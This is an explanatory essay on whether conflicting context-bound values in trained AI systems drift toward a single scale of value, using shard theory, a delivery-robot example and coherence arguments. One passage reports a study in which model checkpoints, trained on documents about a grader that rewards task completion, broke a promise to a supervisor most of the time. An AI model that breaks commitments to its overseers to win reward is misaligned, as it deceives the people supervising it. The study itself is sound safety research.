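# Do conflicts between learned values push AI systems toward a common currency of value?

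## What are context-bound values, and what would it mean for them to share a currency?

A common currency is a single scale on which an agent weighs everything it values, much as prices let a shopper compare bread with bus fares. Economists, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether people and animals have one. The same question arises for artificial intelligence, because training may give an AI system many separate values, each active only in its own kind of situation, rather than a single overall goal. According to one argument, such a system wastes resources when its values conflict, so training on varied tasks will push it toward a common currency. To judge that argument, we need to understand how training could produce separate values and what it would mean for them to share a scale.

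### What reward does to a network

A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which together turn an input (a camera image, a sentence) into an output (a movement, a next word). In reinforcement learning the network acts, a person or a program scores the result, and a training algorithm uses that score, the reward, to adjust the weights. In the simplest of the widely used "policy gradient" methods, the adjustment after an action *a* in a situation *s* is

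Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to the action, R is the reward and α is a small step size. The gradient term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The reward sets how far to move them, and a negative reward reverses the direction. R is not an input to the network. The reward changes how the network acts afterwards, but the network doesn't need to represent reward for this to happen.

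In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues from the example of a person eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that came just before, such as that the shop is nearby, that it is time to take out a wallet, and that a slice within reach goes into the mouth. Few of those thoughts need to be about reward, so learning mostly strengthens habits and wishes about pizza and friends. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens computations about rubbish and bins. The robot may later form a correct model of the button, but its training has not strengthened any computation that aims at the button.

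Turner also distinguishes reward from a utility function. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers, whereas reward changes the network. He first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In November 2022 he withdrew that as a general statement and wrote instead that training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The older wording is still a useful approximation, but the gradient alters whichever weights would raise the action's probability, and those need not be the weights that produced the action.

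Training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this favors aiming at reward no more than aiming at whatever goes together with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the agent will earn the same reward whether it aims at reward, the goal or red objects.

A network might still learn to want reward, and there is now evidence that some networks learn something like this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 language model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other's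 described one that rewards honesty. Both versions then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a copy from late in the run, the first version broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. A language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them that the model can already produce, a case that Turner's essay explicitly left unanalysed.

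A system that judged every option by the reward it expected would have a common currency. But Højmark and colleagues stress that reward-seeking can depend on context: a model may follow rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, and reason about graders only on tasks that resemble its training environments. Reward-seeking of that sort is one more context-bound value. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares three forecasts: that AI systems will pursue reward, that they will hold a mixture of context-dependent patterns, or that they will end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. A system with any of these motivations would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours, so high reward in training does little to show which forecast is right.

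### Shards and their bids

Shard theory is a well-known version of the forecast that training produces context-dependent patterns. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner then worked, defines shards as influences on decision-making that reinforcement events form and particular contexts activate. For instance, when a friend's smile triggers reward, learning strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. This forms a friendship shard, which inclines the person to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby.

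Pope and Turner use juice to illustrate how shards affect choice. A child has drunk juice several times, the sugar has triggered reward, and learning has strengthened whatever brought the juice to the child's mouth. Now the right surroundings activate a piece of learned circuitry, the juice shard. While active, the shard raises the probability of plans that lead to juice according to the child's model of the world, and it may lower the probability of other plans. Pope and Turner call this bidding, and a shard's bid is the amount by which its activity changes the probability of each plan. The term is a metaphor, and the shard need not be an agent with its own strategy.

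Leaving aside the theory's claims about human brains, a shard is a context-bound value, meaning a learned tendency, active only in some situations, to pursue or avoid something. A value conflict occurs when two or more active values favour different actions. Describing values as bidding does not by itself specify how the bids combine in a conflict, or whether they combine the same way each time.

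### A robot with three values

A delivery robot might be trained in three separate kinds of episode. In some, it earns reward for bringing parcels to the right door on time. In others, there are no parcels, and it earns reward for keeping its battery charged. In the rest, it carries glassware around a practice yard, with no deadline and plenty of charge, and earns reward if nothing breaks. If the shard picture is right, the robot learns three context-bound values, triggered by an undelivered parcel, a falling battery and a "fragile" label. No training episode included more than one of these triggers.

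On its first working day, the robot has twelve minutes to deliver a crate of glasses, and its battery is at 9%. The short route crosses cobblestones, which could break the glasses. The smooth route is longer, so the robot would miss the deadline and nearly empty its battery. It could also charge first, but the only charging point is back across the cobblestones. All three values are active, and each favours a different plan. Training never strengthened any particular way of settling such a case, but the robot will still do something.

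### Three senses of a common currency

In the weak sense, the robot's values share a currency if the process that picks its action compares their strengths each time. Bidding already implies this. If the parcel value shifts the odds toward the cobbles by more than the other two values shift them away, the robot will probably take the cobbles. The result need not carry over to the next conflict, where the same stakes and slightly different cues might give the opposite result. Philosophers have a similar idea, but theirs is about which option is truly better, not what an agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports Henry Richardson's term "weak commensurability" for the thesis that in every conflict of values, the options have a true ranking in terms of some value, which may differ between conflicts. "Strong commensurability" requires a single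 value that ranks the options in every conflict.

In the behavioural sense, values share a currency if the agent's choices fit stable exchange rates across situations. An exchange rate is how much of one valued thing an agent will give up for one unit of another. If the robot accepts up to two minutes of delay to save one percentage point of charge, its rate is two minutes per point. A utility function can combine these rates in one formula. The rate may vary with the amounts at stake, since a point of charge can reasonably be worth more at 9% than at 80%, but not with features that don't affect the stakes, such as whether a street looks like the yard where the robot practised charging. Without that restriction, any behaviour would fit some set of rates.

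Values can be clearly ranked without having an exchange rate. The ancient Greeks could see that a square's diagonal is longer than its side, but they had no number for exactly how much longer because they had not recognised irrational numbers. Similarly, a robot that protected glassware however long the delay would make perfectly orderly choices, but no number of minutes saved would lead it to accept one broken glass. The philosopher James Griffin calls this "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outranks any amount of another.

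In the internal sense, a common currency is a single quantity inside the system that represents value and drives choice. A conventional chess program, for example, assigns a number to each position it examines and uses those numbers to pick its move. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, by the philosopher David Spurrett (2014), distinguishes this kind of currency from a pattern in behaviour. In Spurrett's terms, an agent has an "ultimate" currency if its choices roughly agree with any single ranking, which is a looser standard than stable exchange rates. It has a "proximal" currency if its choosing process uses a set of inner states that carries information about the value of the options.

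An animal can act as if it values something without representing that value internally, as Spurrett shows with the giant sea slug. The slug eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs' eggs, but it does not eat its own while laying them. A hormone released during egg-laying inhibits movement of its mouth. An observer could describe the slug as valuing its eggs above a meal, even though nothing in it represents the value of an egg.

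Engineers could build the same split into the robot. They could use fixed exchange rates to work out the best action for every situation, then store only the list of actions and delete the rates. The robot would then trade delay against charge and breakage at stable rates, with no inner quantity for value. Conversely, a network might compute one number for each plan and always choose the plan with the highest number, but double the weight of charge in that number whenever the scene resembled a charging episode. The network would have a currency in the internal sense without stable exchange rates. Evidence for one sense is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and Spurrett notes that researchers dispute whether orderly behaviour implies an inner scale.

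None of the three senses requires a single ultimate goal. *Value Pluralism* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Griffin's view that a "super-scale" does not need a "super-value". Someone who can rank different goods and work out trade-offs between them has a scale, even if no deeper good lies behind it. Bernard Williams likewise called it "utterly baseless" to assume that two considerations can be rationally weighed only by reference to a common third. People weigh beauty against cost, for example. *Value Pluralism* raises a doubt about Griffin's view, because his scale measures "worth to one's life", which looks rather like a super-value. That doubt has force when a scale is offered as a measure of what is really good, but much less when the scale only describes how a robot chooses. The robot's utility function can add up terms for delay, charge and breakage, and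 the total need not be a fourth thing that the robot pursues.

### Additive consistency

Whether several values fit on one scale is partly a matter of arithmetic. A margin is how strongly an agent favours one value over another in a conflict, as a number. Suppose that, in the robot's conflicts, parcels beat charge by 2 and charge beats fragile goods by 1. If all three lie on one scale, parcels must beat fragile goods by 3. This condition is additive consistency:

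m(parcels, charge) + m(charge, fragile) = m(parcels, fragile)

Suppose a margin is the natural logarithm of the odds that the robot favors one value over the other. A margin of 2 for parcels over charge means the robot favors parcels in about 88 of 100 such conflicts. Margins of 1 and 3 correspond to about 73 and 95 in 100.

Additive consistency requires more than a ranking without cycles. If parcels beat fragile goods by only 1, the ranking is still parcels, charge, fragile goods. But no three scores can produce all three margins, because the margins of parcels over charge and charge over fragile goods add up to 3.

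Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, worked out the general mathematics for ranking things like films and web pages from pairwise comparisons. When every pair has a margin and the margins add up in every triangle of three items, one score per item reproduces all the margins. To see why, we can give fragile goods a score of 0 and score every other value by its margin over fragile goods. The triangle condition then makes the margin between any two values equal to the difference between their scores. The robot's scores are 3, 1 and 0, though 13, 11 and 10 would work equally well, since only differences count. Ten values form 45 pairs, but if the condition holds, nine numbers fix all 45 margins, so an agent with many values is unlikely to meet it by accident.

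When the margins do not add up, Jiang and colleagues compute the scores that come closest and use the leftover to measure how badly a single scale fits. With the inconsistent margins of 2, 1 and 1, the best scores are 1, −1/3 and −2/3, and each margin is off by two thirds. The leftover need not be noise, since even one person who judges by several criteria can have preferences that run in a circle. If researchers compare four values only in a ring, the data contain no complete triangles to check, but the margins may still fail to add up around the ring.

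Exchange rates follow the same rule, at least for small changes, but with multiplication instead of addition. If a point of charge is worth two minutes of delay, and avoiding a broken glass is worth five points of charge, then avoiding a broken glass must be worth ten minutes of delay. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) applies the additive condition to language models. It expresses the margin between two values as the difference between their "potentials", so the margins add up by construction at any one state of the model. But a potential depends on the situation, just as the robot may score charge high at 9% battery and low at 80%. A researcher who measured parcels against charge at 9%, and charge against fragile goods at 80%, could find margins that don't add up even though the robot weighs everything on one scale. The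 test therefore works only on margins from comparable situations.

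## Why would separate values act badly when a new situation sets them against each other?

According to the argument for a common currency, a robot that trades its values off at different rates in different situations will, over several conflicts, end up with less of what it values than it could have had. Without this loss, the inconsistency would be harmless.

### The hospital administrator

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), sets out the argument using a case from a psychology experiment. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other things the hospital needs. Most people in the experiment were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Yudkowsky points out that hospital equipment saves lives too, and he gives Robert a budget of $100 million to divide among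 several options. The transplant saves one life for $1 million, a dialysis machine saves three for $100,000, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically saves an expected hundred for $10,000.

Suppose Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he spends $1 million to save one life but refuses to spend about $33,000 per life to save others. Reversing the two decisions would save two more people and leave him with an extra $900,000. As long as Robert pays more for a life in one place than he refuses to pay in another, he can usually save more lives by moving money. Once he can't save any more lives this way, his choices look as if he had a fixed price for a life.

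Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, with none in between, then a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as a price of $590,000. He may think it taboo to price a life at all, and just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. So the argument supports a common currency in the behavioural sense but leaves open whether there is one in the internal sense.

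Robert has only one value, and money is a means to it. A robot with separate values is more like Yudkowsky's Alice, who likes both apples and oranges. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She gave up four apples for each orange she got, but received only two and three apples for the oranges she traded away. If she prefers more apples to fewer, no view of how much an orange is worth in apples can justify all these trades together.

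### Eight points here, three points there

The delivery robot can make the same mistake. In the morning, it accepts an extra parcel in the harbour district that uses 8 percentage points of charge. In the afternoon, on the same battery, it refuses an extra parcel in the old town that would use only 3 points, because the lanes there look like the yard where it practised charging, and the resemblance strongly activates its charge value.

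Each choice is defensible alone. A robot that valued a parcel at 10 points of charge would take the harbour parcel, and a robot that valued one at 2 points would refuse the old-town parcel. But no single rate leads to both choices:

| Extra parcels taken | Parcels delivered | Charge spent | Rate that leads to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 11 | above 8 points per parcel |
| Old town only | 1 | 3 | between 3 and 8 |
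| Neither | 0 | 0 | below 3 |
| Harbour only | 1 | 8 | none |

The robot has followed the policy in the last row, which is dominated because swapping its two choices would deliver as many parcels and use 5 fewer points of charge. Any single cutoff between 3 and 8 would produce that swap. With a cutoff of 10 the robot would take both parcels, and with a cutoff of 2 it would take neither, which would also avoid the waste. By this argument, a consistent rate is necessary, but it can be any rate, including one that would have the robot drain half its battery for one parcel or one that would hardly ever let it leave its charger.

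The full argument runs as follows:

1. Training formed the values in separate kinds of episode, so it never adjusted their strengths relative to each other.
2. In new conflicts, the rate at which the agent trades one value against another therefore varies with cues that have no bearing on the stakes.
3. Where the rates differ, the agent could swap some choices and have as much of everything it values, and more of something.
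4. Whatever favours having more of those things, whether the agent's own reflection or further training, will favour a single rate.

The first two steps are a hypothesis about what training does, and the third is arithmetic that holds under certain conditions. The fourth step requires something that detects the waste and acts on it. The waste comes from two choices taken together, so the argument usually can't show that a single choice is wasteful. One of the robot's three plans for the crate of glasses is wasteful by itself only if it is worse than another plan in every respect.

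### Equal rates at the margin

Most choices are less lumpy than taking or refusing one parcel. Suppose the robot has C points of charge to divide among several districts, and spending cᵢ points in district i delivers fᵢ(cᵢ) parcels on average. Suppose also that returns are smooth and diminishing: each further point of charge adds something, but less than the point before. The robot then delivers the most parcels when

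f₁′(c₁) = f₂′(c₂) = … = λ

Here f′ is the marginal return, the number of extra parcels per extra point of charge. The reason is the same swap on a smaller scale. If another point would bring a third of a parcel in the old town and an eighth of a parcel in the harbour, moving one point from the harbour to the old town gains about a fifth of a parcel. As charge moves, the return falls in the old town and rises in the harbour, until the two are equal and moving more charge gains nothing. The exception is that a district should get no charge if even the first point would bring less than λ.

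The common rate depends on both the robot's values and its budget. With a bigger battery, λ falls and the robot should spend more charge per parcel everywhere. Two robots with identical values but different batteries may therefore have different exchange rates without either making a mistake.

Health economists use a version of this rule to decide which medicines to fund. *Health Economic Assessment* traces it to a 1973 proposal by Weinstein and Zeckhauser. The payer ranks medicines by cost per unit of health gained and funds them in order, starting with the lowest, until the budget runs out. The last medicine funded sets the cutoff. The rule assumes, among other things, that the payer can buy medicines in infinitely small amounts. Without that assumption, an efficient buyer can look inconsistent. In Yudkowsky's example, Robert has $4 million left and can't afford the next-best option, which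 would save 15 lives for $5 million, so he saves 8 lives for $4 million. He could not have done better, even though he paid $500,000 per life and passed up lives at $333,000.

Diminishing returns matter too, because without them, equalising marginal returns can give a worse total. If the number of parcels delivered in each of two districts equalled the square of the charge spent there, splitting 10 points of charge evenly would equalise the marginal returns but deliver only 5² + 5² = 50 parcels. Putting all 10 points into one district would deliver 100.

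For an agent with several values, the more general result is *A fungibility theorem*, which a contributor to the forum LessWrong called Nisan posted in 2013, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong. A policy here is a complete plan for what to do in every situation, and each value Vᵢ scores each policy by how much of its own good the policy should bring. The agent can also pick between policies at random, so any average of two policies is available as well. Under these assumptions, every policy that is not dominated maximises a weighted sum

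w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

for some set of weights, none of them negative. On a graph of parcels delivered against charge left over, the available policies fill a region without dents. At any undominated point on its edge, one can lay a ruler that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the ruler is an exchange rate. Other points on the edge have other slopes, so the theorem, like the robot's table, leaves the choice of rate open.

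Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, objected in the discussion of *A fungibility theorem* that the weights can change with the options available. An agent might choose an undominated option from every menu it meets, even though no fixed set of weights matches all its choices. The robot, for example, takes a parcel for 8 points when the alternative is nothing, but turns down a parcel for 3 points when the alternative is nothing. Neither choice is dominated on its own menu. One reply was that an agent with probabilities for the menus it will meet can choose a single policy for its whole future, and an undominated policy does have fixed weights. Wei Dai answered that this still gives no reason to compute with weights, since the agent may have to reach the decision by some other procedure before it can find them.

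### When there is nothing to swap

The robot can make the swap only if it faces both situations. If it never works in the old town, its disposition to refuse parcels there causes no loss. The loss also depends on how often each situation arises. If the harbour choice comes up every day and the old-town choice once a year, the robot can make one swap a year, and its inconsistency wastes 5 points of charge annually.

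Charge saved in one place must also be usable in the other. Suppose someone fits a fresh battery at noon, and it holds barely enough charge to get the robot home. Then it is sensible for the robot to spend 8 points in the morning, when leftover charge would be useless, and to refuse to spend 3 in the old town that afternoon. A point of charge is worth a different amount in each battery. *Health care input constraints and cost effectiveness analysis decision rules* derives the same result for hospitals. When one input is limited separately from the general budget, as specialist staff might be, a single cutoff can rank treatments wrongly, and the scarce input needs its own price.

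Finally, the goods must count the same in both places. If the harbour parcel is insulin and the old-town parcel is a catalogue, a robot that spends 8 points on the first and refuses to spend 3 on the second has wasted nothing, because the swap would lose the insulin. Yudkowsky allows for such differences, as when Robert might value a ten-year-old's life at five times a seventy-year-old's. The argument then treats the two as different goods, like apples and oranges, and requires a consistent rate between them. But each such distinction rules out some swaps, and if every parcel counts as a separate good, no pattern of deliveries is wasteful.

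A dispute about American safety spending shows how much these conditions matter. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected the costs of 587 measures. The median medical measure cost $19,000 per year of life saved, while the median measure against toxic substances cost $2.8 million, almost 150 times as much. The country was making the same mistake as Robert. In a follow-up, Tammy Tengs and John Graham calculated that the United States could save 60,200 more lives a year by spending the same money differently.

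In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputed the figure. The follow-up covered 90 environmental measures, 79 of which had never taken effect. By her count, the calculation treated at least 59 of those 79 as at least partly in force. Nobody was spending money on those measures, so there was none to move elsewhere. Tengs answered that, according to experts she had consulted, some measures might have been partly in use even though no agency required them. Heinzerling thought it implausible that firms would take on such costs voluntarily.

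She also denied that the goods were the same. The calculation left out the non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems that controls on toxic substances prevent. It counted years of life instead of lives and discounted future years at 5% annually, so the last of 42 years saved counted as about an eighth of a year. Both choices work against measures to prevent cancer, which mostly strikes older people, long after exposure.

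Heinzerling's objections don't affect the arithmetic of the swap, but they do show that an observer can find very different rates and still be wrong about how much an agent is wasting. An observer who sees the robot give up 8 points in one case and refuse to give up 3 in another has to check the batteries and the parcels before calling it inconsistent.

### Dogs, diamonds and a yardstick

An agent might notice this kind of waste in itself. In a 2024 discussion under his essay *Dreams of AI alignment*, Alex Turner imagines that he cares about dogs and diamonds as a shard-based agent would. His dog shard makes him daydream about dogs when he should be working, which makes his life worse overall. If he stopped, he could probably look after more dogs and acquire more diamonds. The habit is therefore a dominated strategy by the standards of both values, and he can see this without an exchange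 rate between them. Turner concludes that, given enough time and enough ability to modify itself, such a mind would settle on a way of deciding in which its values no longer obstruct each other.

Turner accepts that many shard-based minds would end up maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. But he calls this "a somewhat mild statement", because he regards a utility function as a yardstick that the agent makes for its own use. The agent would judge any proposed yardstick by the values it already has. If it could foresee that maximising some function would mean filling the universe with tiny squiggles, half of them vaguely dog-like and half diamond-like, those values would give it a reason not to adopt the function. Turner adds that the agent would not want to use much computation on strange situations it doesn't expect to meet.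 It would become coherent first where it expects to act, which is also where the swap argument has force.

Wei Dai asked why the process would stop short of an explicit utility function that fully represents both values. Such a function seems the surest way to keep them from obstructing each other again, even in unforeseen situations, and it would let the agent merge easily with similar agents. He also doubted that the agent's present values would be much of a safeguard. Shards aren't necessarily clever, so they might pick a bad function by mistake, and competition might push the agent to become an optimiser before it was ready.

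The argument from waste cannot settle this disagreement. It describes how an agent's choices look once no swaps are left, and a set of well-adjusted habits could produce those choices, just as Robert could reach them by adjusting his budget. Wei Dai's case is strongest if unforeseen conflicts keep turning up and a general procedure handles them better than repeated repairs. Turner's is strongest if the agent has little computation to spare and its future is fairly predictable. Earlier in the same discussion, Turner agreed that people will build AI systems that pursue tasks autonomously, but he rejected the further claim that those systems will have the particular internal structure that older theories of AI risk assume.

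### Conflicts without a right answer

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticizes separate values for a different reason. In *Value systematization* (2023), he describes how an agent comes to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which reduces many moral intuitions to a single concern for welfare.

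In the comments, Ngo explains why a mind might do this. He argues that someone whose moral rules conflict has no procedure for such cases, so the right way to handle them is "not really well-defined". His example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts or blocks it, which kills one person. Many people believe that it is right to pull a lever to divert the trolley, that it is wrong to push a person into its path, and that using a lever or one's own hands makes no moral difference. Each rule sounds reasonable, but together they give no consistent answer.

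The complaint that separate values act badly in a new conflict applies even to the first conflict an agent meets, and it doesn't concern waste. One commenter objected that people with conflicting rules don't freeze. They hesitate, then do one thing or the other, as if they had added up two utility functions. Ngo replied that this misunderstands such people, because the point of their approach is to reject that kind of calculation.

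The commenter's point is hard to dispute for the robot, because its network will produce some action whatever its values are. "Undefined" can only mean that the robot's values don't determine which action is right. That is a practical problem for an agent that tries to justify its choices, but not for one that just follows whichever impulse is stronger. Ngo notes that deliberation can become slow when rules clash, as it does for religious scholars who argue endlessly over how a text applies to modern life. He also expects highly capable minds to have ways of noticing and correcting thoughts that don't make sense.

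Ngo's remedy also goes further than a common currency. With a stable exchange rate, the robot still values both parcels and charge, whereas systematization may replace the values it started with. Ngo gives the example of someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only as a means, and starts lying whenever it is useful. He thinks the pull of simplicity is opposed by what he calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. He expects early human-level AI systems to be more conservative than people, because they are less limited in size and data than human brains and so have less need to simplify. He agrees that all this is very speculative.

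### Bad by whose standard?

A sceptic can object that waste looks bad only to an agent whose preferences are already consistent. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a person prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with a slice of mushroom pizza, this person pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and one penny less, but they welcomed every swap. It isn't obvious why someone with circular preferences should give more weight to the lost penny than to the three improvements in pizza.

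The robot's case is easier to answer because dominance compares policies one value at a time. Delivering one parcel using 3 points of charge is better than delivering one using 8, since the number of parcels is the same and more charge is left. This comparison needs no exchange rate between parcels and charge, so it doesn't assume the common currency it is meant to support. It also doesn't require the agent to rank every pair of options, so agents with incomplete preferences can avoid waste too. It assumes only that more of each value's good is better, other things being equal, and that the total across situations is what counts.

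For context-bound values, the assumption about totals is the doubtful one. Harbour cues may trigger a tendency to deliver the parcel at hand, and that tendency may never have applied to parcels in the old town. The swap replaces the harbour parcel with one in a place where the tendency is not active. If the two parcels are different goods by the robot's own values, it has wasted nothing by those values. But the company that owns the robot counts total parcels and electricity, and it has still lost 5 points of charge.

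Turner's daydreamer can look back over a working life and see that past choices have been bad for both the dogs and the diamonds. A system that never compares its choices across situations cannot do this, so a standard for judging those choices would have to come from outside it, for instance from a reward that counts parcels and charge in the same way everywhere. Training on that reward would favour the swap even if nothing inside the robot represented the loss.

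## Can an agent avoid waste without ranking everything on one scale?

If an agent can check for waste without an exchange rate, it might be able to avoid all waste without settling how many points of charge a parcel is worth. A few AI researchers and philosophers have argued about this since 2019, and one of them changed his mind.

### Gaps and ties

Decision theorists usually assume that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a test that separates an unranked pair from a tie. Someone indifferent between two pots that each hold ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still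 be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

No utility function can represent such a gap as a tie. It would have to assign the same number to the album, the egg, and the egg with a dollar, even though the person prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

The delivery robot would have gaps in its preferences if it preferred one plan to another only when the plan was at least as good for both parcels and charge, and better for one of them. For example, it would have no ranking between a plan that delivers 2 parcels and leaves 30 points of charge at the end of the day, and one that delivers 1 parcel and leaves 50. It would still have no ranking between them if the first plan left 31 points instead of 30.

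The robot still has to do something when it can't compare its options, and it may pick at random, so gaps in its preferences are easy to miss in data on its choices. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply preference data for aligning AI systems generally have to favour one of two alternatives and can't report that they are unable to compare them.

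Many writers on AI risk had held that mathematical theorems rule out gaps in an agent's preferences, because an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley went through the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of these is completeness, which rules out gaps, but dominated strategies play no part in the theorem. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete. Using these theorems to show that an agent must rank everything on one scale to avoid waste would require a separate argument that gaps cause waste.

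### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes a pizza buyer who prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone, but won't swap one topping for the other. Wentworth suggests thinking of this buyer as a committee of two. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other cares only about getting mushrooms, and they accept a trade only if neither loses by it. They therefore agree to add either topping, but not to swap one for the other.

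Each trade this committee accepts leaves both members at least as well off as before. If both care about money, no series of such trades can leave the committee with its original pizza and one penny less.

If any agent's preferences never run in a circle and there are finitely many options, some committee of this kind has the same preferences. The construction also covers agents whose choices depend on how they reached their present state. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which is famously hard to exploit. A market's behavior at given prices depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, who will never spontaneously agree to redistribute it. A robot could work similarly if its parcel value and its charge value could each block a plan.

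The pizza example is less of a challenge to utility functions than it looks. Scores of 0 for cheese, 1 for either single topping and 2 for both would describe the same buyer, as long as the buyer doesn't swap between options with equal scores. Scoring fails only when there is a further option, like the egg with a dollar, which is also when vetoes start to have a downside.

### Trading vetoes

Four years later Wentworth decided that he had been wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit the AI researcher Nate Soares with the reason, which is that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with these utilities:

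| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive random offers to trade their current pizza for another, and either can refuse. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either one. John blocks trades from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks trades from anchovy to pepperoni.

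In a simplified version with only one offer, half the time they start with mushroom and can switch to anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and can switch to pepperoni. With vetoes they never switch, and their average utility is 2 for David and 1.5 for John. If both give up these vetoes, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2, because they end up with anchovy as often as before but with pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

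If the second offer is three times as common as the first, a full exchange of vetoes makes David worse off, because he loses anchovy too often. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract at signing. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability one third. The pair then have anchovy as often as they did before the contract, pepperoni replaces mushroom, and each gains a quarter of a point on average.

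The draw removes the troublesome gap whichever way it turns out. If David gives up his veto, the pair rank everything: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, only anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked against each other, and the pair act as if both had the same score.

Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A and ranks neither against C. A randomised contract can make B more likely and A less likely without changing the probability of C. The agent therefore has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, and that reason remains until a utility function describes its choices.

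They present this argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and list its weaknesses. The members look ahead when they sign but not when they trade. That would be odd in a person, but it makes sense if a designer, evolution or a training algorithm shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. The members must also agree about how likely each offer is, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both. Commenters added that contracts can take a lot of resources to make, and that completing the preferences gains nothing if one of the necessary trades can never happen.

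### Memory and foresight

Thornley had already answered the usual argument against gaps, which relies on a "money pump", a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. Suppose the robot has a plan that delivers 2 parcels and leaves 30 points of charge. A dispatcher offers a plan with 1 parcel and 50 points. The robot ranks neither plan above the other, so it picks at random and happens to switch. The dispatcher then offers 2 parcels and 25 points. The robot can't rank this against its current plan either, and if it switches again, it delivers the same 2 parcels as in its original plan but has 5 fewer points of charge.

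An agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The robot turned down 2 parcels with 30 points, so it refuses 2 parcels with 25. Thornley shows that this policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, given three assumptions. Its preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), it must know which offers are coming, and it must be able to predict its own later choices. The policy could force a bad choice only if every remaining option were worse than something the agent had refused, and an agent that foresaw this would not have made the choices that led there.

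John and David have the opposite problem, because they need to accept one trade to reach a better one. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley blamed their loss on the "myopic veto rule", which judges each trade by itself. He proposed the Caprice Rule instead. Under it, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, then chooses arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know that accepting anchovy will bring an offer of pepperoni, they can't stay with mushroom under this rule. They may end up with anchovy or pepperoni, and they don't have to rank the two.

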